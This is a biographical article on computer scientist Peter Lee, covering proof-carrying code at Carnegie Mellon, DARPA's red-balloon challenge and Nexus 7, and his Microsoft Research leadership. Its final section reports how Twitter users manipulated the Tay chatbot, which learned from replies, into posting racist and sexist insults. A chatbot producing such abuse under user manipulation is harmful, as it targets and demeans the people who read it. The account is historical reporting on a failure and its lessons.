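# Peter Lee: a professional biography, from Carnegie Mellon and DARPA to Microsoft Research

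## Who is Peter Lee, and what did he do at Carnegie Mellon?

Peter Lee is an American computer scientist. He spent the first half of his career at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked on software security and on compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions. While there, he and George Necula, then a doctoral student, devised proof-carrying code, a method for showing that a program from an untrusted source is safe to run. In 2009 he moved to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. He joined Microsoft in 2010 and came to lead its research organisation and its work on health. In the autumn of 2026 he announced that he was leaving Microsoft.

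His main posts, in order:

- 1987: research scientist at Carnegie Mellon, rising to full professor in 2000
- 2000 to 2004: associate dean for undergraduate programmes in the School of Computer Science
- July 2006 to August 2007: vice provost for research
- September 2007 to August 2009: head of the Computer Science Department
- 2009 to 2010: founder and director of DARPA's Transformational Convergence Technology Office
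- 2010: managing director of Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond, a post that Microsoft (2010) announced that July
- 2013: head of Microsoft Research
- 2015 to 2020: head of NExT, the part of Microsoft Research that turned research into products, and later of Microsoft Healthcare as well
- 2020: head of Microsoft Research again, as GeekWire reported at the time
- March 2026: president of Microsoft Science, a post he took on handing Microsoft Research to Igor Tsyganskiy, according to GeekWire
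- October 2026: on his way out of Microsoft, with plans to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI, as he told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*

### From Michigan to Carnegie Mellon

Lee finished his doctorate at the University of Michigan in May 1987 with a thesis called *The automatic generation of realistic compilers from high-level semantic descriptions*. Programmers usually write a compiler by hand, so the meaning of the language is defined partly by a manual and partly by whatever the compiler does. Lee's thesis instead proposed describing formally what each construct of the language means and having a tool produce the compiler from that description. The word "realistic" in the title refers to the need for such a compiler to be good enough for practical use.

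He joined Carnegie Mellon the same year. According to his curriculum vitae, he started as a research scientist and became a full professor in 2000. The biographical sketch attached to *Testimony of Peter Lee* (Lee, 2009) lists his research areas as software reliability, program analysis, security and language design.

During those years, Lee and five colleagues developed TIL, a compiler for the programming language ML, and presented it in 1996. ML has a strict type system, so the compiler rejects a program that would, for example, treat a number as a memory address. TIL translated the types along with the code, so the machine-level program still had types that could be checked.

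In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) traced their idea to a puzzle. Suppose one party compiles an ML program and throws away the source. How can it convince a second party, who does not trust it, that the remaining machine code is safe? Necula and Lee proposed sending the code with a proof that it is safe.

### How proof-carrying code works

The setting was the operating-system kernel, the core of the system, which has access to all of the machine's memory. A kernel can run faster if applications may install small pieces of their own code inside it. But a mistake in that code, or malice, can overwrite anything. The existing defences either slowed the code down with checks while it ran or asked the kernel to trust somebody, such as the maker of a compiler. Proof-carrying code moves the work to the sender:

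1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a precondition, meaning the facts the receiver promises will hold when it calls the code.
2. The sender applies the procedure to its program, proves the resulting formula, and packs the machine code and the proof into one file.
3. The receiver takes out the machine code, derives the formula again for itself, and checks that the enclosed proof really proves it.
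4. If the proof passes, the receiver runs the code with no safety checks during execution.

The receiver has to derive the formula itself, because otherwise a sender could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant. This also protects against tampering, since changing the code will very likely change the formula, and the old proof will no longer match it. If an altered file does pass, the altered program still satisfies the policy.

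The procedure works backwards through the program from its last instruction. A load from memory adds the requirement that its address be readable, and a store adds the requirement that its address be writable. For arithmetic, the procedure replaces the register's name in the formula with the expression the machine computes for it. At a conditional branch, the formula splits into two parts, each conditional on the outcome that leads to it. The final formula states that, for all register values and all memory contents, if the precondition holds, then every requirement holds.

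A small example is a packet filter, a routine that the kernel calls on each incoming network packet to decide whether an application should receive it. Under Necula and Lee's policy, a filter may read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, and may jump only forwards, so it always finishes. The kernel guarantees that register r1 holds the packet's address and r2 its length, which is at least 64 bytes. It also guarantees that the filter can safely read at r1 + i whenever i is a nonnegative multiple of 8 less than r2.

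Say the filter needs to know whether a packet uses the internet protocol, IP. The two bytes that give the answer sit at offsets 12 and 13, so the filter loads the eight-byte word that starts at r1 + 8. The procedure meets one load and produces one demand:

*for all register values and memory contents: precondition ⇒ readable(r1 + 8)*

The proof is that 8 is a multiple of 8 and less than 64, which is at most r2, so the kernel's guarantee covers i = 8.

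If a careless programmer loads the word at r1 + 64 instead, the kernel's guarantee covers i = 64 only when the packet is longer than 64 bytes, and the kernel doesn't guarantee that length. The formula is false for a packet of exactly 64 bytes, so it can't be proved, and the kernel rejects the filter. The programmer can fix the filter by making it check first that r2 is greater than 64 and stop if it isn't. The formula then requires r1 + 64 to be readable only if r2 is greater than 64, which can be proved.

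### The 1996 experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha, a fast processor of the time, and used a prototype assembler to produce the files with their proofs. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are network protocols. The last two columns show the one-time overhead for the receiver.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Time to check proof (ms) | Memory to check proof (KB) |
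|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code they verified. When the theorem prover needed no help, it took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times longer than it took to check one. When it got stuck, a person had to add a new fact about arithmetic. The prover kept these facts and eventually handled most practical filters without help, though Necula and Lee called the prover "admittedly a toy".

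To measure speed, they replayed a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy Carnegie Mellon network on a 175 MHz workstation and compared their proof-carrying filters with three alternatives. The BSD Packet Filter, the standard method, interprets each filter step by step, checking as it goes, and was about ten times slower than theirs. Software fault isolation adds checks to the machine code around memory operations, and the proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters protected this way. They were also faster than filters written in the safe part of Modula-3, a language whose compiler the kernel has to trust. There was no way to tell that compiler that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so it kept bounds checks that the proofs made unnecessary.

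The tenfold gap comes mostly from running tuned machine code instead of interpreting a program, and anyone who hand-writes assembly for a kernel will see a similar gap. The 25% difference is more informative because Necula and Lee added the fault-isolation checks to the same assembly code, so it measures the time the checks add. They even relaxed the rules for fault isolation by letting its filters read a whole 2,048-byte block, whatever the length of the packet.

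Checking the proof takes time at the start, so a filter saves time overall only after it has run for a while. The TCP filter broke even after 1,200 packets against the BSD filter, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took roughly half a minute to arrive.

The paper won a Best Paper Award at a 1996 conference on operating systems design, according to the conference's page for the paper. According to Lee's 2009 biographical sketch, it later received a Hall of Fame Award from the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, and several of his papers received "test of time" awards.

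### What the proof leaves out, and why few people used it

A safety proof covers only what the policy states. A filter can be safe in this sense and still discard every packet its owner wanted. If the kernel's designer forgets to forbid something, code with a valid proof can still do it. The packet-filter policy covered memory and termination. Necula and Lee left guarantees about the use of other resources, such as the release of locks, to future work.

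The receiver still has to trust its own formula-deriving procedure, its proof checker, and a simplified model of the processor that leaves out caches, timing and interrupts. Necula and Lee kept these trusted parts small. Their checker was about five pages of C, short enough for a suspicious reader to rewrite. Checking a digital signature can take less computation, but it establishes only where the code came from, and a signer can sign an unsafe program.

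Producing the proofs was harder. No algorithm can find them all, and loops are the worst case. Each loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and the 1996 system could not find invariants itself. Necula and Lee tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of an IP header. It ran twice as fast as the C version in the kernel and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the invariant by hand. Proofs can in principle also grow exponentially with the length of the program, though none of their examples did.

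Few programmers will write invariants for assembly code, so in 1998 Necula and Lee presented a certifying compiler. The programmer writes in an ordinary safe language, and the compiler helps produce the proof, using information it has about why its output is safe.

Research on the idea continued for years. IMDEA Software's *Proof Carrying Code*, a page from a later project called Mobius, credits Necula and Lee's "seminal work" and still calls the method "promising", which suggests it had not got far outside research. The Linux kernel instead analyses small extension programs itself when they load, so programmers don't have to produce a proof. This requires a more complicated analyser inside the kernel, which Necula and Lee had wanted to avoid.

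### Cedilla Systems and the Java lawsuit

Lee and Necula also tried to turn it into a product at Cedilla Systems, a Pittsburgh start-up. They targeted Java, the language of the early web, whose selling point was that a computer could safely run programs from strangers. Java programs are sent as bytecode, an intermediate form that the receiving machine checks and then interprets or translates, which makes them slower.

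*A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000) described Cedilla's alternative. A compiler on the developer's side turned bytecode into native code for Intel processors and produced a proof that the code obeyed Java's typing rules. A thin layer on the receiving machine checked the proof and installed the program. A slow or even buggy compiler would not endanger the receiver, because a wrong translation would fail the check.

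Proofs had shrunk to between 10% and 40% of the size of the code, and an early result with a new encoding suggested 5% to 10%. The comparison with 1996 is loose because the processors and policies differed, but the downward trend is clear enough. The compiler was still unfinished. It lacked threads (several strands of a program running at once) and the loading of new classes while a program runs, both of which real Java programs rely on, and it did not yet remove redundant array-bounds checks. Colby and colleagues announced a demonstration with a small graphics program and a plan to release the system, but gave no speed measurements.

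Lee also dealt with Java as an expert witness. His 2009 sketch lists testimony in the "Java lawsuit" between Microsoft and Sun Microsystems, the company that developed the language. His curriculum vitae lists him as an expert for Microsoft. Microsoft had licensed Java from Sun in March 1996. Microsoft's chronology of the litigation shows that it was countersuing Sun by October 1997.

Sun and Microsoft disagreed over what the licence allowed Microsoft to change. In November 1998 a federal judge, Ronald Whyte, issued a preliminary ruling that required Microsoft to support Sun's standard interface between Java programs and native code, and to switch off by default some keywords it had added to its Java tools. Microsoft (1998) said it would comply. The companies settled in January 2001. The chronology lists sworn declarations by several of Microsoft's witnesses but none by Lee, so it doesn't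 show what he argued. Lee joined Microsoft nine years after the settlement.

### Dean, vice provost and department head

By then Lee was spending much of his time on administration. As associate dean from 2000 to 2004, he ran the undergraduate programmes in computer science. According to his biographical sketch, this period brought a number two place in the Gourman Report, a college ranking, and a sixfold increase in the number of women enrolled. The sketch gives no head counts or starting year for the increase, and a dean is rarely the only cause of such a change.

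In July 2006 he became vice provost for research, overseeing research with annual spending of more than $400 million. He held that post for a little over a year before taking over the Computer Science Department.

He was also active in the politics of research funding. In 2009 he was the incoming chair of the Computing Research Association, which represents more than 200 university departments, laboratories and professional societies in North America. He was also vice-chair of a DARPA advisory board on information science. On 1 April that year he testified before the science committee of the US House of Representatives on a bill to renew the government's programme for coordinating research in networking and information technology.

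He supported the bill but spoke mostly about research funding and which agencies provided it. He told the committee that the National Science Foundation provided 86% of federal support for academic computer science, a far larger share than in any other field. He blamed DARPA for much of this, saying that its heavy use of security classification and frequent "go/no-go" reviews, after which a project could lose its funding, had driven universities out of its programmes. He said that increases at the science foundation had "merely offset" the loss, and that researchers competing for one agency's grants had become wary of risky ideas.

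Lee asked Congress to press the health, energy and homeland security agencies to fund more university computing research, and to protect long-term and small-scale work alongside the large projects the bill favoured. He also wanted a second round of an earlier science foundation programme for ambitious computing projects. He was speaking for the people who would receive the money, but his complaint about DARPA was specific, and he had already set it out in *Re-envisioning DARPA*, a paper he wrote with Randy Katz. He went to work at DARPA within months.

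Sources disagree about when Lee headed the department. His curriculum vitae gives September 2007 to August 2009, but the National Academy of Medicine's short biography, *Peter Lee, PhD*, lists him as a professor from 1987 to 2005 and head from 2005 to 2008. Neither the start nor the end of the Academy's dates for his headship can be right. In June 2007, McCloskey (2007), in *CMU Goes Inside for New Computer Science Leader*, reported that Lee, then vice provost, would succeed Jeannette Wing as head on 1 July, and in April 2009 Lee told the House committee that he was head "today". The vitae's dates fit both statements. July was probably the announced start and September the actual one, since the vitae also places him in the vice provost's office until August.

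The end date of Lee's headship is a little less clear, but August 2009 remains the best date. In May 2010, *Carnegie Mellon Appoints Head of Computer Science Department* (Schaffhauser, 2010) still called Lee the "current head" and reported that he was moving to DARPA, with Wing due to return to the job on 1 July. By then Lee had been at the agency for months. The university probably did not name a permanent successor until 2010. Microsoft's biography lists him as "a professor and the head" of the department from 1987 to 2010, but those dates fit his whole time at the university, not his headship.

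## What did he do at DARPA?

Regina Dugan, a DARPA programme manager in the 1990s, became the agency's director in July 2009 and soon invited Lee to start a new office there. She shared his view that DARPA had neglected universities. *New Directions at DARPA* (Lazowska and Patterson, 2009) reported that she toured campuses that September and admitted that the agency had to win back top researchers in computer science and other fields. The following March, she told a House subcommittee that DARPA's funding of university research had fallen by about half in real terms between 2001 and 2008 (Dugan, 2010, *Statement by Dr. Regina E. Dugan*). She added that the annual "go, no-go" decisions, which Lee had also criticised, had made it hard for universities to commit to graduate students.

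Lee started in September 2009. According to Lazowska's *Peter Lee on the future of DARPA* (2010), he took leave from his post as department head, which probably explains why the press still called him the department's head in May 2010. He had expected to set up an office for computer science research, but was instead given "a mission that didn't even mention computers," he says in GCN's *Departing DARPA exec leaves legacy of creativity* (2010).

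### The job and the office

DARPA pays universities and companies to do research and has no laboratories of its own. In March 2010 it had seven office directors and 101 programme managers. The programme managers devise and oversee the projects. An office director recruits them and keeps their work roughly in line with the office's theme, which the head of the agency sets. The agency opens and closes offices as its interests change.

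Lee's office was the Transformational Convergence Technology Office (TCTO). Its mission was to develop research programmes that would help the country anticipate "strategic surprise", according to MIT CSAIL's *DARPA/TCTO Overview*, the abstract of a talk he gave three months into the job. Most of the research involved computers. The abstract lists social media, synthetic biology, high-performance computing and networking, and *DARPA Crowdsourcing Chief Joins Microsoft* (Kenyon, 2010) adds machine intelligence and resilient computing systems. The TCTO's brief also included trying unusual ways of doing research, such as prize contests and crowdsourcing, which means splitting a task among many people, usually online.

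Transformative Apps, a programme that began under Lee, applied this to military software. New applications for soldiers' handheld devices could take years to arrive, partly because suppliers built hardware and software as one package. DARPA wanted an app store where many developers would compete and the government would pay according to how much soldiers used each app.

### Ten red balloons

The idea for Lee's best-known project came partly from a speeding stop. The week before he was due to start, Dugan asked him to come to Washington at once to meet the defence secretary, Robert Gates. Lee had no concrete plans to present. Police pulled him over on the drive from Pittsburgh, and he thought of Trapster, a phone app whose users mark speed traps on a shared map. He suggested to Gates that a similar map could track possible bomb attacks in Afghanistan, and Dugan encouraged him to pursue it.

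She also told him to direct a project by ten military officers who were spending three months at DARPA. In Knies's interview for Microsoft, *New Redmond Lab Head Seeks Elegance*, Lee recalled that the officers were polite to him but furious once he had left the room. He turned down their first two proposals and lectured them on social media. They then proposed using homemade surveillance to search for missing children or downed pilots, an idea inspired by a news story about students who had photographed the earth from a weather balloon. Lee pointed out that the law bars the military from spying on US citizens, and suggested having people search for the balloons instead.

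Dugan announced the DARPA Network Challenge on 29 October 2009. On 5 December, DARPA moored ten red weather balloons in public parks across the mainland United States, including Union Square in San Francisco and Centennial Park in Atlanta. The first person or team to report all ten locations would win $40,000. A senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the government, had called the task "impossible" by conventional methods.

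Many of the reports that reached the teams were false. Some were honest mistakes by people who had seen a different red balloon, but rival teams also deliberately spread misinformation, and some people edited photographs. Someone flew a decoy in Michigan, attended by a fake DARPA official. To weed out false sightings, teams compared the sender's internet address with the reported location, examined photographs, and sent trusted members to look. They also traded balloon locations with each other.

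A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes. DARPA gave that time in its project report (DARPA, 2010) and in a report to Congress (DARPA, 2011), and Dugan's testimony and the team's own paper agree. It also fits the "less than 9 hours" in DARPA's press release from that day (DARPA, 2009). The "less than seven hours" on DARPA's web page is a mistake.

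Accounts of the turnout vary too. Lee told Knies that about 4,400 teams had registered and several million people had taken part. DARPA's project report lists 4,367 registered individuals, 50 to 100 serious teams, and about 350,000 participants, including people who only knew about the contest and were willing to report a balloon. Some teams' estimates of this passive audience would bring the total to over a million, but "several million" looks too high.

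### How the winners paid people

The MIT team put up its website only two days before the contest. It began with four people and had recruited almost 4,400 about 36 hours later. Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, explained how. The team promised to spend the prize, if it won, on the people who had helped, with up to $4,000 for each balloon. The finder would get $2,000, the person who had invited the finder $1,000, the person who had invited the inviter $500, and so on, halving at each step. In a chain of *n* people, the person at position *k*, counting from the one who signed up directly with the team, receives:

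*$4,000 / 2^(n − k + 1)*

Suppose Alice signs up on the website and invites Bob, who invites Carol, who finds a balloon. Here *n* is 3. Carol receives $2,000, Bob $1,000 and Alice $500, for a total of $3,500, which leaves $500 of the $4,000 unspent. A longer chain would leave less, but the payments would always total less than $4,000, so the team could not overspend however many people joined.

If the team had paid only finders, Bob would have had little reason to tell Carol about the contest, since she might find a balloon before he did. Under this scheme, he earns money when she does. Carol loses nothing by joining through Bob's link, because the finder gets $2,000 however many people are above her. Pickard and colleagues also considered the case in which each new recruit reduces everyone else's chance of finding the balloon. They proved that inviting all one's friends is still the best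 response when everyone else does the same, provided no single person can keep half the population from hearing about the contest.

The scheme has a loophole, which is that people can invent recruits. If Carol signs up a made-up friend and reports the balloon in that name, she collects both the finder's share and the inviter's:

| | Honest report | Carol invents one recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Carol | $2,000 | $3,000 |
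| Bob | $1,000 | $500 |
| Alice | $500 | $250 |
| Unspent | $500 | $250 |

With enough invented names, she could get almost the whole $4,000. The team found no sign that anyone had succeeded. In *Time-Critical Social Mobilization*, the version published in *Science*, Pickard (2011) suggests that people had too little time to notice the loophole, and that having to give a social security number to get paid may have put them off.

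It is less clear that the payments won the contest. The Georgia Tech team came second with nine balloons, although it had promised its winnings to the Red Cross and had only about 1,400 active members. George Hotz, a hacker with a large Twitter following, announced his effort an hour before the start and got eight, four by trading. In its project report, DARPA found no decisive advantage in MIT's and Georgia Tech's strategies and pointed to the teams' much greater media exposure. CNN interviewed the MIT team on the day of the contest.

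The MIT team disagreed, noting that Twitter messages about it fell after its win, just when the press coverage arrived. But its own data are consistent with publicity having played a large part. Members recruited an average of 0.93 others each, excluding people who joined alone and recruited nobody. A chain of invitations eventually dies out when that average is below one, so the team needed new people to keep arriving at its website directly. Its recruits formed 845 separate chains or trees. Rutherford (2013) later concluded that mass media were not the only possible explanation for the result, but that the contest was at the limit of what this kind of mobilisation can do, with a significant risk of failure even in good conditions.

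### Nexus 7

DARPA had military uses in mind from the start. Its project report proposed repeating the experiment in another country, such as Turkey, while keeping the team leaders abroad. The report also included the MIT team's warning that people would probably recruit their friends only for a cause they thought was good.

Lee's next project used data that the military already had. Someone told him that DARPA might be able to get several hundred intelligence feeds from Afghanistan in near real time, and he wondered what large-scale data mining could do with them. He consulted Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, because the problem resembled predicting what customers will buy. One question was whether potato prices in local markets correlated with later insurgent activity.

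This became Nexus 7. After visiting Afghanistan in early 2010, Dugan wanted DARPA to contribute technology to the war immediately, and she made Nexus 7 her priority. It started that summer under Randy Garrett, who had worked on big data at the National Security Agency. Lee had created the programme and ran it from his office, while the team worked at desks in the hallway outside and kept cover stories ready for visitors. Lee left for Microsoft in September 2010, on the same day the team was leaving for Afghanistan, and later said, "I should have been with them."

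Lee was responsible for the idea, the first team and the work in Washington, and others ran the deployment. In Afghanistan the analysts struggled to get intelligence from military officers, and much of what they got was written reports, which were hard to put into a computer model. Radar data rarely covered the same place over time. General David Petraeus, who had taken command that summer, was unenthusiastic, but the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General James Cartwright, backed the programme.

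Dugan said that Nexus 7 made its "first discoveries" after 82 days. Shachtman (2011) publicly revealed its role in the war in *Inside the Pentagon's Secret Afghan Spy Machine*. He reported that DARPA's leaders considered it a breakthrough in data analysis, while some intelligence staff at the front considered it a glorified graduate-school project that was wasting tens of millions of dollars on technology the military already had. One person familiar with it told him, "There are no models and there are no algorithms," just "200 lines of buggy Python code".

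An unnamed former official, by contrast, told *The Wall Street Journal* that Nexus 7 predicted attacks with 60% to 70% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common attacks were. If insurgents attacked a district in 65% of weeks, somebody who predicted an attack every week would be right 65% of the time. Lee said the team had used the latest research in machine learning and data mining, which contradicts the critic. Both could be partly right if methods that looked good in Washington failed on the data available in Afghanistan, but the programme was classified and neither side offered evidence outsiders could check. The Pentagon later called Nexus 7 a success, but no public evidence shows that it helped operations, and it didn't change the course of the war.

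A separate programme, More Eyes, used the balloon contest's methods in Afghanistan in 2011, after Lee had left. Its contractors gave Afghans phones with GPS and held contests to map buildings and streets, without telling them that the military wanted the results as intelligence. The programme found that only 4% of the population had the access and skills to use the internet, and DARPA let the contract lapse at the end of the year.

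### Why he left, and what he left behind

Lee started at Microsoft on 27 September 2010, after about a year at DARPA. He told Knies, an editor at Microsoft, that Microsoft Research was the best computing research organisation in the world and that, having worked in a university and in government, he couldn't pass up the chance to work in industry too. He was unlikely to say anything less favourable to an editor at his new employer. But he also called the chance to rebuild computing research at DARPA "intoxicating", and there is no sign of a quarrel with Dugan. Dan Kaufman, who directed another DARPA office, took over Lee's programmes and planned to continue them in the same way.

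Lee had only a year to build a research office at DARPA, and descriptions of what he achieved there have grown over time. NIST's 2016 biography, *Peter Lee*, describes the TCTO as creating "research and development programs" in computing and related areas. A later AcademyHealth biography credits Lee with "operational capabilities" in machine learning, crowdsourcing and big-data analytics, and gives the Network Challenge and Nexus 7 as examples. Microsoft's current biography and MIT Technology Review's speaker profile, *Peter Lee*, repeat the phrase without the examples.

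The 2016 wording is closer to what the evidence shows Lee did. An operational capability should be something soldiers or analysts can use in their work, and the Network Challenge was a one-day experiment. When DARPA had to tell Congress what it had handed on, it listed discussions with military, intelligence and law-enforcement organisations, and the lessons the ten officers took back to their services. Nexus 7 fits the description better because a team took it to a war zone and worked with live intelligence, but the deployment began as Lee was leaving and its value is still in dispute.

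## How did he rise at Microsoft Research, and how did he come to leave?

Lee took over Microsoft Research's flagship laboratory in Redmond in September 2010, reporting to Rick Rashid, who had led Microsoft Research since its founding in 1991. Lee succeeded Rico Malvar, who became chief scientist for the whole organisation.

Lee told Knies that he saw research as three "lanes" that should get about equal emphasis. In one lane, researchers follow their curiosity. In another, they solve problems for Microsoft's product groups or work out ideas for new businesses. In the last, they look for surprises, including ideas that could threaten what Microsoft already sells, and he expected this work to upset people sometimes.

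He soon tried this thinking on a project to improve teleconferencing. In *Innovator Instigator Peter Lee Shakes Up Microsoft Research*, a 2014 profile in Government Technology, Lee recalled asking the researchers why they were doing it. They said they wanted to make business meetings more efficient. He thought that goal unlikely to lead to anything surprising, and asked instead whether musicians in different places could play together. A violinist and a pianist can't tolerate the short delay that people in a meeting can, so attention turned to reducing it. Lee thought the results could also improve Skype calls and the link between an Xbox and its controllers.

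### Head of Microsoft Research

In July 2013 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, reorganised the company. Rashid moved to the operating systems group, and Lee, who by then led Microsoft Research's American arm, succeeded him, taking charge of about 1,100 researchers. Some investors had long wanted the researchers to work more directly on products, but Lee promised university researchers that month that nothing would change. "No part of Microsoft's business can tell us what to do," he said, GeekWire reported.

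His main example in support of this independence was speech recognition. A few years earlier, some of Microsoft's researchers had wanted to try neural networks on it, and Lee admitted that he would have been sceptical. From 2009 they worked with Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, and by 2011 their system got one word in seven or eight wrong instead of one in four or five, a drop of roughly 40%. Lee gave these error rates in Xconomy's *The Future of Microsoft Research* (2013). Microsoft then built the method into Xbox, Bing and Windows Phone. Lee concluded that managers should put aside their own technical judgement and bet on people. It is a good example, but he chose it because it worked, so it doesn't show how often such bets fail.

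He also defended the cost of Microsoft Research, about 1% of the company's budget, which he told Xconomy was roughly what Microsoft spent on artwork and lawns. He wanted his researchers to publish more and called the industry's growing secrecy "a dangerous trend". They published the basic research on Kinect, the Xbox's motion and voice sensor, but didn't disclose how Microsoft would use that research in future products.

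Early in 2014 Lee still worried that his researchers were "perhaps too devoted to helping Microsoft win in the market today", as he put it in Scientific American's *How Microsoft's 1 Percenters Balance Basic Research with Short-Term Success*. But by that summer the organisation had moved closer to the products. Harry Shum, Lee's new boss and executive vice-president for technology and research, was placing at least one researcher in every product planning team.

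According to Government Technology, Lee required his managers to have plans and results in four kinds of research: work that solves immediate problems, improves existing technology, could disrupt a market, or only satisfies curiosity. The product lane of 2010 had in effect become two of the four categories, although that doesn't show how he divided the money. He also set up a Special Projects group for riskier ideas.

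### The Silicon Valley laboratory

On 18 September 2014, researchers at Microsoft Research's Silicon Valley laboratory learned that it was closing. Microsoft had opened the lab in 2001, and its staff worked mainly on distributed computing (in which many machines share a task), privacy, security and related theory. The Computing Research Association's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley* (2014) reported that researchers had one day's notice. Omer Reingold, who lost his job there, wrote on the blog Windows on Theory (2014) that cardboard boxes were waiting when people got back from the meeting, and that they had until the end of the weekend to clear their things.

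Microsoft told GeekWire that it was cutting about 50 research jobs in an "organizational consolidation" and moving some of the work to Redmond, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. These were among the 18,000 job cuts that Satya Nadella, the new chief executive, had announced in July.

On 14 October a group of well-known computer scientists published a letter to "Harry, Peter, and Jeannette", meaning Shum, Lee and Jeannette Wing. Wing had run Carnegie Mellon's computer science department before and after Lee, and was now a vice-president at Microsoft Research. IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* reported their objection that universities hire on a yearly cycle, so researchers dismissed in the autumn might not find academic posts until September 2015. The professors also said that Microsoft had damaged its reputation as an employer and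 that they could "no longer recommend it as highly" to their students. They asked the company to help pay for temporary university posts and to explain what it now wanted from industrial research.

Shum replied for Microsoft in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*. He wrote that every part of the company had to share in the cuts, that Microsoft Research still had more than 1,000 people, and that its commitment to fundamental research had not changed. He promised to join the effort to help those affected but gave no details, and he did not explain why Microsoft had chosen this laboratory.

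Reingold insisted that the Silicon Valley laboratory was not closed for lack of results. His colleagues had found a way for Microsoft's cloud to store data reliably with less duplication, and one reader of his post cited an estimate on a collaborator's web page of hundreds of millions of dollars in savings. Reingold guessed that Microsoft Research was moving away from academic-style work and had closed its most academic laboratory to signal the change. Another reader suggested that managers had to cut 5% and preferred closing one laboratory to trimming them all. The cut of 50 posts out of about 1,100, or 4.5%, fits that suggestion, but it leaves open why Silicon Valley was the laboratory closed.

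Welsh (2014), a computer scientist who thought the letter "incredibly haughty", argued that nearby companies would hire the researchers at once and that Microsoft owed professors no explanation. He was probably right about the jobs, since Reingold himself wrote that competitors were eager to recruit his colleagues and that they would all find new jobs. But many of those jobs would have required the researchers to give up their own lines of research, which was a large part of the professors' complaint.

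It is hard to say how much of this was Lee's doing. Nadella ordered the wider cuts, and Shum was Lee's superior. But Shum wrote that each organisation was accountable for its own changes, which suggests that Lee and the other leaders of Microsoft Research had a say in where to make its share of the cuts.

### NExT

Lee thought too few of Microsoft Research's ideas were reaching customers, and early in 2015 he proposed that perhaps 15% of the organisation should work in a new way. He recalled in Business Insider's *When Microsoft needs a tech 'miracle,' this is the team* that Shum and Nadella told him he was "being way too timid". About 500 researchers, half of the total, moved into New Experiences and Technologies (NExT), which Lee ran. Wing ran the other half, who continued to choose their own questions.

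Quartz described the split as Nadella's decision to end the research division's isolation and put half of its staff to work with product teams. In Lee's account, he had the idea and his bosses expanded it, which is compatible with Quartz's description. Lee, who had earlier told professors that no business unit could direct his researchers, now ran an organisation that existed to serve the business.

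A team in NExT had to apply for money much as a start-up would:

1. It stated one specific goal as a yes-or-no question, such as whether it could build a bot that people would want to talk to every day.
2. A "launch team" of executives considered the idea, in the way that partners in a venture capital firm consider an investment.
3. If they approved, they released money and staff, and later judged the team by its answer to the question.

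Each project then went to one of three groups. Yi-Min Wang's group solved problems for product teams, such as those building the HoloLens headset. Norm Whitaker's took on long shots, and Hsiao-Wuen Hon's worked in China.

Whitaker's group came up with the idea of putting data centres under the sea. In a two-year test, only 8 of 855 servers failed, about an eighth of the rate in Microsoft's data centres on land, according to preliminary results reported in Wikipedia's *Microsoft engineering groups*. Even so, Microsoft did not go on to run its cloud from undersea data centres.

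A biography of Lee from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, lists DNA data storage and new chips for Microsoft's cloud among the other projects he oversaw. DNA storage encodes a digital file as a sequence of the molecule's four chemical bases. The chips reached customers sooner than DNA storage. By 2016 Microsoft was fitting its servers with FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, to speed up Bing and the cloud's network traffic.

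Some of the work on such lists began before NExT. The chip project was already several years old, and Skype's translation feature, which Business Insider credits to NExT, depended on advances in speech recognition that the old Microsoft Research had made by 2011. In cases like these, NExT contributed by getting existing research into products, as Lee had set out to do.

In September 2016, Microsoft combined NExT with its research laboratories and the engineers behind Bing and the Cortana assistant in one AI and Research Group under Shum (Microsoft, 2016). Lee continued to lead NExT.

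### Tay

The chatbot Tay was NExT's best-known project and its worst failure. Hon's group had a hit in China with XiaoIce, a chatbot that some users said they had fallen in love with, and Microsoft wanted to know whether a similar bot would appeal to young Americans. Its researchers and the Bing team built Tay to write in the style of a 19-year-old woman and released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016.

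Tay used people's replies to refine its model of conversation, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, and its website read "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". This let strangers influence what it wrote, and within hours users were sending it abuse. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay first repeated their messages and later produced racially and politically charged ones of its own. It posted racist, sexist and xenophobic insults, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours of its launch.

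A filter can stop a bot from repeating the insults people type, as can removing its repeat function, but a bot that has learned to insult people is much harder to fix because the problem is in the data it learns from. Microsoft never said publicly how much of the damage came from repetition and how much from learned behavior.

On Thursday a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". The next day Lee published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), saying Microsoft was "deeply sorry". He wrote that his team had built filters, tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked the particular attack that users found on the first day. He accepted full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for not foreseeing the attack, but did not describe the weakness it exploited. He also argued that developers could not predict every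 misuse without learning from mistakes in public.

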